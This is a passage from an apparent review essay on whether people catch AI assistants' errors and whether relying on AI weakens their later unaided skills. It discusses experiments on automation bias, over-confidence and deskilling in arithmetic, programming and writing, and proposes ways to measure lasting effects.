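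These replies are persuasive for learners who want to improve and for institutions that can choose which tools people use. They are less persuasive for someone who only wants an answer, or for a student who can close the school's tutor and open another assistant. A trial can show whether a design protects the skills of people who use it, but not whether people would choose that design outside the trial. Liu and colleagues also doubt that surface-level changes will be enough, and call for rethinking how developers build AI systems to work with people.

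### Where the three views part

The same finding can mean different things under the three views. If people do worse after losing access to AI, someone who thinks reliance is normal will ask why they should have to work without it. Someone who emphasizes design will ask whether the AI gave them answers or hints. The finding supports the case for compounding only if people also become worse at catching errors and the errors they miss cause further harm. The table shows what to expect under each view.

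| Disputed question | The risks compound | Reliance is normal | Design decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people catch the AI's errors? | Less often as their trust grows | Individuals may not, but other checkers can | More often if the tool makes checking easy |
| Does AI help weaken later work without it? | Yes, because it replaces practice | Perhaps, but this matters little while AI is available | Mainly when it gives answers instead of hints |
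| Do losses last and reach the skill of checking? | Yes, and people may not notice | Some skills fade, but experts keep the ones that matter | Only if people stop practising |
| Can conversation with an AI strengthen a false belief? | Yes, especially in people who check poorly | Yes, as conversation with a bad human adviser can | Yes, if the AI flatters users, but it could also correct them |
| Can errors become entrenched across many users? | Yes, because copies look like agreement | Not while some people still go back to the evidence | Less easily if systems show where claims come from |
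| Does less human effort thin shared knowledge? | Yes, and later answers get worse | Not if people put the effort they save into other useful work | Less if tools encourage people to contribute |
| Which remedies work, and on what? | Early action, before people lose the ability to notice errors | Reliable checkers whose errors differ from the AI's | Tools that leave people some of the thinking |

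## Do people catch the AI's errors?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of one's own attention and judgment. Psychologists described it in the 1990s and distinguished two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as the charity volunteer did when she published the 8% figure. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the aid didn't flag it, as the volunteer would if an assistant proofread her report and overlooked a wrong date.

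Experimenters usually measure overreliance by planting wrong answers in an AI's output and recording what share of them people accept. This share is the 1 − *d* in the formula *e*(1 − *d*), where *e* is the AI's error rate and *d* is the user's catch rate. A good experiment also needs a group without AI, because people make mistakes on their own. It needs some correct AI answers as well, because a person who rejected everything would catch every error but get no benefit from the AI.

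### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments of this kind with 1,372 people. It uses "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. It defines "offloading" more narrowly than usual, using it only for delegating a task while still thinking about the result.

Participants answered seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that comes quickly to mind is wrong. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in a chat window beside each question. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

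The first experiment involved 359 people in a laboratory, 121 of whom had no AI. Those without AI answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People with AI answered 71.0% correctly when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. The figures for people with AI include the nearly half of questions on which they never opened the chat. When they opened it, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

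So people rejected wrong answers more often than correct ones, but they still accepted four wrong answers in five. That figure overstates the harm the AI did, because the planted answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better starting point for estimating the harm. If the AI affected accuracy only when people opened the chat, a wrong answer lowered their accuracy by about 27 percentage points (14.3 ÷ 0.528), and a correct one raised it by about 46. Shaw and Nave also judged surrender by which answers people adopted, not by how carefully they thought, so someone who studied the explanation and found it convincing counts as having surrendered.

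Overall, people with the AI got about 51% of the questions right, slightly more than people working alone, even though the AI was wrong half the time. At these rates, an AI would improve its users' results if it were right on more than about 36% of such questions. This supports the view that reliance is normal, at least for questions that people often get wrong by themselves. The volunteer's question was different because she could have found the right figure in the register.

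### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. In the third, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. The table covers only questions for which people opened the chat, and its last column is *e*(1 − *d*) with *e* = 50%.

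| Condition | Correct AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers followed (1 − *d*) | Passed errors as a share of all AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 93% | 80% | 40% |
| Second, no time limit | 80% | 75% | 37% |
| Second, 30 seconds | 67% | 72% | 36% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 88% | 80% | 40% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 92% | 58% | 29% |

People given only 30 seconds showed no sign of telling the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones, although some may have run out of time. Paying people and giving them feedback raised the share of wrong answers they rejected from 20% to 42%. They also followed slightly more of the correct answers, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious.

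Wrong AI answers still lowered the accuracy of participants who received payment and feedback. They answered correctly 64.2% of the time without AI but only 45.5% when the AI was wrong, a drop of about 19 points. For the other participants, the drop was about 12 points, from 42.4% to 30.7%. Because Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback, their experiment can't show which of the two helped. Outside the laboratory, people with a lot at stake may get no feedback.

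### Declining to answer

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, varied only the stakes. They also let people decline to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. AI systems tend to get such details wrong because little text online mentions them, and the model in these experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

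In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a later experiment, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76. When people gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, those with AI asked it less often and got 17% right, but they still almost never declined to answer.

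Reminding people of the money before every question had a little more effect. Those with AI then declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%, but paid participants without AI declined 41%. The results were similar when the advice appeared automatically.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain this, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that. Someone whose assistant has mostly been right about other things has some reason to believe it about a film. She can't tell which questions the AI is likely to get wrong, though, and she can't judge this from how fluent an answer is.

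### Wrong verdicts on headlines

People seem harder to mislead when they already have an opinion. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, which is now several generations old. The fact-checks labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and were inconclusive on the other two. But they labeled only three of the 20 true headlines true, labeled four false and were inconclusive on 13.

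ChatGPT's fact-checks did not significantly change how well people told true headlines from false ones. Fact-checks written by people widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points, mostly by raising belief in true ones. ChatGPT had confirmed very few true headlines, so its fact-checks had little chance to raise belief in them.

When ChatGPT labeled a true headline false, belief in it fell by about 13 points. ChatGPT made this mistake on 10% of the headlines, so it worsened roughly 1.3% of all judgments (10% × 13%). This is a net change from what people believed without AI, so it is not directly comparable with the 80% of wrong answers that Shaw and Nave's participants followed. Belief in false headlines also rose by 9 points when ChatGPT gave an uncertain verdict. The value of *e* depends heavily on whether these uncertain verdicts count as errors. *Beyond AI advice*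 (2026), a reanalysis of these data, counts them as errors and puts the model's accuracy at 52%, although only 10% of its verdicts were plainly wrong.

A more recent experiment used a much better fact-checker. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 Americans question web-searching chatbots built on GPT 5.1 about headlines, and rate their trust in each headline on a five-point scale before and after. When a headline was true, a correct verdict raised trust by about one point and a wrong verdict lowered it by about as much. People resisted more when a chatbot called a false headline true, which raised their trust by only 0.3 to 0.5 points. A correct verdict on a false headline lowered trust by about 0.8 points.

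The chatbots were right about most headlines, so they helped on balance. People showed some ability to tell good verdicts from bad ones, but for true headlines the size of the shift in their trust gave almost no sign of it. The researchers measured changes in trust and did not ask people to accept or reject each verdict, so their results don't give a value for *d*.

### When people are told to check

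In most of these experiments, people could have missed an error because they didn't check or because their check failed. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating failed checks, because the participants' only task was to judge whether an AI had correctly extracted details, such as a study's location, from articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong.

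Some participants had the full article, others had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third group had an AI's explanation. The researchers had instructed the AI to justify the answer whether or not it was right. The paragraphs made people faster, and their judgments were about as accurate as those of people with the full article. The explanations also made people faster, but those people caught fewer errors.

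### Effort and confidence as evidence

Surveys of workers are weaker evidence of whether people catch errors. In 2025, Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers, whose jobs consist mainly of handling information. According to *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), workers who were more confident in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. The effort they still made went less into producing information and more into verifying it and fitting it together.

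The survey result is consistent with people checking less as they trust AI more. It could also mean that confident workers used AI for easier tasks or had learned which answers needed checking. Nobody planted errors in their work, so the survey can't show how many they missed. Effort also doesn't show whether someone caught an error. An accountant may need only a glance to see that a total is ten times too large, while a colleague spends an hour polishing a report and leaves a false figure in it. Trattner similarly notes that self-reports of reduced effort describe an experience and do not demonstrate a loss of skill.

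Kewenig and colleagues also found that people's impressions of an AI's help can be misleading. In their experiment, 297 workers wrote two briefs with AI. For the first brief, some used an interface that made them specify their goals and break down the task before the AI wrote a draft. These workers produced better briefs, but rated the AI as less helpful and the work as more demanding. Conversely, in a car-shopping experiment described in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), people enjoyed searching with an AI more than ordinary search even when the AI led them to less accurate decisions.

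People overrate their AI-assisted answers, but part of this overconfidence exists without AI. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people without AI were 65% confident on average and got 46% right, a gap of about 20 points. With AI, they were 77% confident and got about 51% right, a gap of about 26 points. Their confidence did not fall significantly when they happened to receive more wrong answers from the AI. In the third experiment, which measured confidence question by question, people were about equally confident whether the AI was right or wrong. The gap between confidence and accuracy was far larger on the film questions, probably because people had known how little they remembered until the AI gave them an answer.

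### Would people catch rarer errors?

How often current AI systems make mistakes depends heavily on the question. Irons and colleagues had to ask their model for false answers, because all 15 of the answers it first extracted from the articles were right. The GPT 5.1 chatbots labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the political slant the researchers had given them and on whether the headline was true. The rest of their verdicts were wrong or inconclusive. AI is probably less accurate than this in ordinary use, since these chatbots had to consult fact-checking sites where possible and the false headlines came from such sites.

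Marcoccia and colleagues also tried their film questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash. These stronger models often answered correctly, but all three failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives. *GauntletScore* (2026) reports that leading models still add unsupported claims even when they have the source document. A user therefore can't rely on one general error rate, because an assistant that almost never misreads an article may still be wrong about most of what the article leaves out.

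Older research gives some support to Bainbridge's argument that people stop paying attention when errors become rare. People who search images for a target, such as a weapon in luggage, tend to miss it more often when targets are rare. But the planted-error experiments described here used AI that was wrong about 30% of the time, half the time or almost always, so they can't show how many errors people catch when an AI is wrong once in fifty answers.

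The rarity of an AI's errors may also matter only if people learn how rare they are. Shaw and Nave's participants seemed not to notice how often the AI was wrong until they got feedback, and then they rejected more of its errors. With the same feedback on a very accurate AI, people would learn to trust it and might check it less.

The harm this could do is limited. If people miss 80% of the errors of an AI that is wrong in 2% of its answers, 1.6% of its answers are errors that get through. If they stop checking completely, the share rises to 2%, an increase of only a quarter. But if someone who catches 80% of the errors stopped checking, five times as many would get through. The case for compounding therefore depends more on whether people who check well continue to do so than on the typical participant in these experiments.

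### Who catches more

Some people caught more errors than others. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong answers. People who enjoy effortful thinking were more accurate when the AI was wrong and used it less. Those who trusted AI more consulted it more often and followed more of its wrong answers. This fits the claim that trust reduces checking, but the comparison is between different people in a single session, so it doesn't show that anyone's trust grows with use.

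Trust can also fall quickly. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), a small study of people checking articles that contained data, one participant got an incorrect verdict from the AI tool at the start and didn't use it again in that session. Participants who worked with data or AI deliberately limited their use of the tool to keep control of the analysis. Such people may be safer because they check better or because they ask the AI less, but asking less would protect them less if their employers made AI hard to avoid.

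Even experts sometimes miss AI errors when the stakes are high. *GauntletScore* reports that a public database listed 2,292 court cases involving fabricated or suspect AI content by November 2026. In one American case, a court sanctioned three attorneys after eight of nine citations from their firm's AI tool turned out to be fictitious. Lawyers know how to look up a case, so such failures probably happen more because they don't check than because they lack skill. The database doesn't show how common these failures are, because nobody has counted the filings in which lawyers used AI and caught its mistakes. It also contains only errors that somebody eventually noticed, which somewhat supports the view that others can catch what a user misses.

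People can also fail to benefit from correct answers. Blanchard and colleagues describe a medical experiment in which members of the public used AI to identify a condition and decide what to do about it. They did worse than the AI models alone, and no better than people using their ordinary resources. Making users more suspicious could therefore lead them to accept fewer wrong answers but also to make less use of correct ones.

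### What would settle the question

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish three things that experiments often conflate: whether people suspect an answer, whether they check it, and whether it affects their decision. Nearly all the studies in their review measured the decision, and few measured suspicion or checking directly. A better experiment would record which answers people checked against a source, whether the check exposed the error, and whether the error reached the finished work. It would also count the correct answers that people rejected.

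To test whether people miss rarer errors more often, researchers would have to randomly assign participants to AI systems that differ only in how often they err, and follow the participants through weeks of ordinary work. They would need to include both experts and novices, and to correct the planted errors before anyone acted on them. The experiment would be expensive. To observe 1,000 planted errors, researchers would need 1,000 people to read 100 answers each if one answer in a hundred were wrong, but only 20 people if half the answers were wrong.

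## Does AI help weaken later work without it?

A person who accepts an AI's errors may still be able to find them later. To learn whether AI help changes what people can do by themselves, researchers have one group work with an AI and another without it, then give both groups the same test without AI. The results depend heavily on what the AI did for people and what the comparison group did instead.

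### Fractions and reading

Liu and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind with 1,222 people. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, and some of them could ask OpenAI's GPT-5 for help in a panel beside each problem. The researchers had given the model the solutions, so anyone who typed "answer?" immediately got the correct answer. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip problems, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

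People who had worked with the AI solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked without it throughout. The AI group also skipped more of the problems, 20% versus 11%.

Liu and colleagues probably overestimated this gap because of whom they excluded. They dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. Someone who couldn't do fractions would fall short when working alone but could reach three by copying the AI's answers. As a result, they dropped 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group but only 6 of the 191 people with AI. If the two groups were equally able to begin with, about 44 people who stayed in the AI group would have been dropped if they had worked without AI. In the extreme case where those 44 solved none of the final problems, the rest of the AI group solved about 75%, and the gap disappears.

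Liu and colleagues recognized the problem and ran the experiment again with 667 new participants. Everyone first did three easy fraction problems without help, and the researchers dropped those who solved none. This time that removed about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the comparison group. The comparison group also had a side panel of worked examples, which disappeared before the final problems, so both groups lost a form of help at the same point.

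The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the comparison group 77%. This difference is about a third as large as the original one, but chance alone would rarely produce it. The difference was 7 points among people who had solved all three easy problems, although the reported participant counts for this check don't quite add up. The AI group again skipped slightly more problems, but chance could easily explain that.

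The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test. After answering five questions with or without AI, 168 people answered three more without it. The AI group got 76% right and the comparison group 89%. The last column of the table is an approximation, calculated by dividing the share of problems solved by the share not skipped.

| Experiment and group | Solved | Skipped | Solved, of those attempted |
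|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, original: had AI | 57% | 20% | 71% |
| Fractions, original: no AI | 74% | 11% | 83% |
| Fractions, repeated: had AI | 71% | 10% | 79% |
| Fractions, repeated: no AI | 77% | 7% | 83% |
| Reading: had AI | 76% | 8% | 83% |
| Reading: no AI | 89% | 1% | 90% |

Skipping seems to account for part of each gap, but the AI groups also did worse on the problems they attempted. The last column may understate that difference, since people probably skip the problems they find hardest.

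A loss of ability is unlikely to explain the reading result, since answering five questions with an AI can't have made adults much worse at reading. It may have made them less willing to read two dense paragraphs closely. The comparison group had also practised the format, in which nearly every question asked how the author of one short text would respond to another. In the fraction experiments, one of the three final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, exactly repeated a practice problem. People in the comparison group had already worked on it themselves, while someone in the AI group might only have copied the answer.

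Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons people gave up sooner. An AI that answers in seconds may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder than before. People who don't struggle with problems may also never find out what they can solve. The first process would reinforce itself, because each request for help would make the next one more tempting. That would support the case for compounding, but the experiments didn't measure how hard the work felt or whether people asked for more help as they went on.

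### Was it the answers?

In the repeated fraction experiment, 61% of the AI group had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for the hint-seekers. They also gave up more often, skipping 13% of the problems, compared with 5% for the hint-seekers and 7% for the comparison group. Their solve rate was 11 percentage points lower than on the easy problems at the start, while the comparison group's stayed about the same.

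Since people chose how to use the AI, the randomized part of the experiment shows only that access to it lowered the average by 6 points. If all of the harm fell on the people who asked for answers, the AI lowered their scores by about 10 points (6 ÷ 0.61), and they would have solved 75% without it. If it harmed everyone who used it equally, it lowered their scores by about 7 points. The hint-seekers, despite their good results, would then have done better without it, solving about 83%. Both accounts fit the averages, though the groups' similar scores on the easy problems weakly favour the first.

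A better test would assign people at random to an AI that gives answers or one that doesn't. Bastani and colleagues did something close to this in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), about a thousand high-school students took part. Students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. These are relative differences, so if the students without AI had averaged 60 marks on the exam, the chatbot users would have averaged about 50.

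Other students had a tutor version, with safeguards meant to support their learning. Later papers disagree about how well it worked. Liu and colleagues write that the tutor partially mitigated the harm, Trattner writes that it largely did, and Kewenig and colleagues write that guardrails reversed the harm. By all three accounts, students did better on the exam after using the tutor than after using the unrestricted chatbot. This comparison supports the view that a tool's design determines whether it weakens later work, and it is stronger support than the comparison of hint-seekers with answer-seekers, because both versions used AI and the students did not choose between them.

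The experiment doesn't establish why the tutor worked better. As *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out, experiments like this one assign people an interface or a type of feedback, and at most partly observe how they then divide the work with the AI. A student can ignore a tutor's hints or study a chatbot's full solution line by line, so we can't be sure of the natural explanation, that the tutor left students more of the thinking.

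### Learning a programming library

Most of Liu's participants already knew how to do fractions. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people learning something new. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used the programming language Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that handle several tasks at once. Each participant had up to 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. One group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request, and the other group did not. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. They knew the quiz was coming, but the researchers had also encouraged them to work as fast as they could.

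The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, so the AI group's score was about a quarter lower. Anthropic, the AI developer that ran the study, describes the difference as 17%, but it is 17 percentage points. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, which could be due to chance. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, which used up much of the time it might have saved them.

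The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding out why code fails). Participants without AI had run into more errors while building the features, including errors involving concepts that the quiz later covered. Shen and Tamkin suspect that fixing those errors taught them to debug. If so, using AI removed the practice that programmers need to check AI-written code. But the AI group had learned less about Trio, not lost an existing skill, since nobody in either group knew Trio beforehand.

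The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked. Four people who left all the coding to the assistant finished fastest and averaged 39%. Four others who kept asking it to find and fix errors averaged only 24% and were also slow. Seven people who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, close to the group without AI. Two people who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result had the highest average, 86%. With groups this small, one strong programmer can change an average by many points. The people who asked about concepts may also have been better programmers to start with.

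### Essays and brain activity

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) is harder to interpret. Its 54 participants, in three groups of 18, wrote essays with ChatGPT, with Google Search or with neither. The researchers recorded electrical activity in the participants' brains and found weaker connectivity, or less coordination between brain regions, in the ChatGPT group. Participants in that group were also less likely to be able to quote a sentence from the essay they had just written.

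Weaker connectivity while someone uses an AI isn't evidence that the AI has harmed their brain. Reading and editing a paragraph is a different task from composing one, so one would expect different brain activity even if using the AI had no later effects. People also have less reason to remember a sentence they didn't write, which explains the memory result.

A final session came closer to testing what people could do afterwards. Eighteen participants switched conditions: some who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it, and some who had written alone now used it. Only about nine people switched in each direction, so one or two unusual writers could have changed the result. The 18 may also have differed from the 36 who didn't take part. *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) notes that the experiment included no test of writing skill without AI. The experiment suggests that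 people are less involved in essays that an AI helps them write, but it provides very little evidence that they become worse writers.

### Better letters after AI practice

Lira and colleagues tested unaided writing and found that practice with AI improved it. In their first experiment, 2,238 people took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as keeping a text brief and making it easy to navigate. Some then practised by rewriting a poor cover letter alone. Others practised with an AI tool that instantly rewrote the letter according to the principles, and the rest didn't practise. Finally, everyone rewrote a new letter without AI and could earn money for doing it well.

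People who had practised with the AI typed far less and said they put in less effort, but they wrote better letters in the test. They scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher than people who had practised alone, so the average member of the AI group did better than about 65% of the other group. The advantage was just as large one day later, when 87% of the participants came back for another test. Most people asked to predict the result had expected practising alone to teach more.

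The scores may partly reflect how closely the letters resembled the AI tool's own work, because GPT-4o graded them on the same five principles that the tool applied. Its grades agreed fairly well with those of human raters and another AI model. But human readers choosing which applicant to interview saw a smaller difference. They preferred the AI group's letters 54% of the time, compared with 50% for letters by people who had practised alone. In another experiment, with 2,997 people, practice with the AI led to slightly higher scores than feedback from professional editors, but human readers did not prefer either group's letters.

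An experiment with 2,003 people helps to explain the gain. Some participants didn't practise and only looked at a letter that the AI had rewritten, but they improved as much as people who had used the tool. So the improvement seems to have come from seeing a good example. A textbook could also provide one, but the AI produced it immediately and for the letter the person was working on.

AI also appears to have worked well as a coach in a trial of 968 people described in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. The participants did all the practice of responding with empathy themselves, while the AI assessed their attempts and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most of the qualities measured.

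In a study by Karny and colleagues (2024), participants made a series of decisions in a changing situation and did better while they had AI help. According to Trattner, the researchers detected neither a later loss of skill nor any sign that people had learned from the help. This null result is evidence against a large effect in that task if the experiment was big enough to detect one, but it doesn't rule out a small effect. An experiment with only a few dozen people would probably have missed the 6-point difference that Liu and colleagues found with 585.

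### Why the results differ

A student can learn to write a cover letter by reading a finished one, because the short paragraphs and clear layout she is trying to learn are visible on the page. The answer to a fraction problem doesn't show how to solve it, since 11/20 doesn't reveal how anyone got there from (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5. Lira and colleagues make this point and doubt that their result would carry over to mathematics or programming, where seeing a correct answer may teach much less. In those subjects, an AI would have to show its method, and the student would have to follow it.

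The order of the work may matter too. Kewenig and colleagues describe an experiment in which students who had to come up with ideas before consulting an AI had no advantage at first, but made the largest gains on a later task without AI. What people learn can also depend on the kind of explanation the AI gives. Trattner cites a study of exercise recommendations in which people who received contrastive explanations, which compare one option with another, did better alone immediately afterwards than people who received explanations of only the AI's own choice.

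The comparison group matters just as much. In the fraction experiments, people who got a problem wrong saw the correct solution, so those working alone could learn from their mistakes. Practice on cover letters was much less useful without the AI. People who practised alone and received one suggestion for improvement did no better the next day than people who hadn't practised. The better the practice it is compared with, the more likely an AI is to look harmful rather than helpful. A trainee at the housing charity who practises reading the register with a patient colleague will probably learn more than one who asks an assistant for the figures. But a trainee might learn more from the assistant than from studying the register alone with nobody to correct him.

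Some comparisons mix the effect of AI with differences between people. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles, could then request AI help, and finally worked without it. In the final stage, people who had requested help solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. But people who find puzzles hard have more reason to ask for help, so the slower group might have been slower anyway. The experiment also randomly varied the cost of asking the AI, which provides a better way to separate the AI's effect from people's ability, but this comparison doesn't use that variation.

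Publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results, may also distort the evidence. Kewenig and colleagues cite a warning that it makes any overall verdict on AI and learning premature. The cover-letter result is striking because most people expected the opposite. A study that found no difference between two groups of students would be harder to publish and would attract less attention.

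### What a test minutes later can measure

People who lose a tool may do badly at first and recover quickly, so testing them right away can exaggerate how much skill they have lost. Liu and colleagues' test had only three problems, so it can't show whether the AI group would have caught up by the tenth. The group could have been out of practice after doing little arithmetic for several minutes, or annoyed at losing a tool that did it for them. Removing a panel of worked examples from the comparison group was a sensible precaution, but losing a few examples is less frustrating than losing the answers.

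An immediate test can also miss harm. Someone who uses an AI for ten minutes misses very little practice, but someone who uses one every day for a year might go months without it. Small losses could add up, or people could learn to use the AI in ways that avoid them. Liu and colleagues say they can't tell which would happen, or whether the effect they found would last even a few hours.

The same difficulty applies to learning, since good results straight after practice may not last. Shen and Tamkin tested their programmers just after the coding task, and Anthropic acknowledges that the quiz may not predict how well they eventually learn Trio. Some of the AI group might have caught up in their first week of using Trio at work, while others might have kept asking the assistant to write their code, which could have widened the gap.

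A delayed test like the one Trattner proposes would avoid this problem. He also recommends comparing AI practice with both active practice and no extra practice. Lira and colleagues come fairly close to this, although they waited only a day. Evidence of deskilling also requires an earlier measurement of the same people. Liu and colleagues have one for their repeated fraction experiment, but the early problems took one step each and two of the three final problems took more, so the 11-point drop among people who had asked for answers can't be read as an 11-point loss of skill. A fair comparison would use equally hard problems before and after, with enough time in between for a temporary slump to pass.

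## Do losses last and reach the skill of checking?

A test minutes after practice can't show whether AI use has a lasting effect on people's ability to check claims. The delayed test that Trattner proposes, on new claims and without AI, could. He calls the result the epistemic transfer effect, and it depends on what the comparison group did instead of practising with AI:

epistemic transfer effect = later accuracy after AI practice − later accuracy after the comparison activity.

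His other measure, the tool-removal cost, is accuracy now with the AI minus accuracy now without it.

The delayed test has to use new claims because a test on old ones would partly measure whether people remembered the AI's verdicts. Researchers also have to decide which resources people may use during the test. Someone who can't judge a housing claim from memory may still know how to find the answer in a public register, and a closed-book test would miss that skill.

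### Why a negative result need not mean deskilling

Suppose a housing charity trains two groups of new staff to judge published claims about housing. For a month, one group practises with an AI assistant and the other with the register and other public records. The charity then gives the first group new claims and randomly chooses which ones they may use the assistant for. They judge 92% correctly with it and 66% without it, so the tool-removal cost is 26 points. Two weeks later, both groups judge another set of claims without AI. The first group gets 64% right and the other gets 72%, so the epistemic transfer effect is −8 points.

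These figures may look like evidence of deskilling, but they fit two different histories.

| Possible history | Both groups before training | Later, after AI practice | Later, after practice with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups improved | 60% | 64% | 72% |
| The AI group got worse | 72% | 64% | 72% |

In the first history, the AI group learned something, but less than it could have. People lost skill only in the second. The charity could tell the two apart only if it had tested everyone on equally hard claims before the training.

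Even in the second history, the assistant may not have caused the drop. To find out, the charity would need a third group that spent the month on unrelated work. If that group also fell from 72% to 64%, people lose this skill whenever they stop practising, and using the assistant did no more harm than a month's leave.

The drop in score when the AI is removed is even weaker evidence of lost ability. If a better assistant raised the score with AI from 92% to 97%, the drop would grow from 26 to 31 points even though nobody's ability had changed.

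Trattner uses the phrase "verification on loan" for a tool that helps people now but leaves them no better later than the comparison activity would. People may still have learned from using the tool. In his example, they later judge 70% of claims correctly whether they practised with AI or alone, but only 60% if they didn't practise.

### Practising on news and health claims

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed people for four weeks as they practised spotting fake news with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The news items were headlines with images, half real and half AI-generated fakes. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, people judged four items alone, discussed them with the chatbot, and judged them again. They then judged new items alone. Of the 105 people who started, 67 finished all three sessions and passed the attention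 checks.

Discussing an item with the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. But when people judged new items alone straight afterwards, their accuracy fell over the weeks and was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of this fall came from mistaking fakes for real items. They probably hadn't just become more willing to believe everything, because they didn't recognize more of the real items.

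The 15.3-point fall is a poor measure of lasting loss. People made these judgments near the end of a 40-minute session, after discussing four other items at length. By the third session, they may also have been tired of the task. Rani and colleagues think fatigue or short-term dependence on the chatbot explains at least part of the fall.

The judgments people made at the start of each session are more informative, because two weeks had passed since the previous session. Accuracy on these judgments was 6.8 points lower in the last session than in the first, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. This is weak evidence that people got worse, but stronger evidence that they didn't improve much, even though the chatbot had explained how to judge such items in two earlier sessions.

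As Trattner notes, the experiment also lacked a group that did the same task for a month without AI. Such a group might have declined too, because its members got bored or because the later items happened to be harder.

Some participants seemed to think they were learning. Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 as starting out doubtful of the chatbot and ending more confident in it. One of them complained in the first session that it cited no sources, and said in the last that it had taught them to compare several sources. The accuracy figures are averages across all participants, so some of these people may have improved, but the averages show no sign that the chatbot taught people as much as they thought.

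How the chatbot talked to people may have mattered. When it asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse on fakes during the conversation but better when they judged new ones alone afterwards. People who emphasize design would expect this. But guiding questions correlated only modestly with later accuracy (0.29), and Rani and colleagues examined so many conversational strategies that a few would probably look helpful by chance.

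Trattner describes a larger study of health claims that he and his collaborators ran with 552 American adults. One group saw an AI's verdict first. Another saw the evidence and had to judge the claim themselves before seeing the AI's verdict, and a third practised with sources. About eight days later, 474 of the participants returned to judge 16 new claims with evidence but no AI.

Making people judge the evidence first gave them no detectable advantage over showing them the verdict first. Their estimated odds of answering correctly were lower, with an odds ratio of 0.79. If people who saw the verdict first got 70% right, those who saw the evidence first would get about 65% right. The plausible range runs from virtually no difference to a gap of about 11 points. The study therefore doesn't show that the more demanding design harms learning, but it doesn't support the idea that the design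 helps, either. Because every group practiced, the study also can't show whether anyone gained or lost skill overall.

Neither study tested whether people would still catch an AI's errors. Rani and colleagues checked their chatbot beforehand and removed the six items it got wrong, while the assistant in the health study always gave the correct verdict. So participants could trust the AI almost completely without being misled. Someone could become worse at spotting fake headlines but stay alert to mistakes in a chatbot's reasoning, or the reverse.

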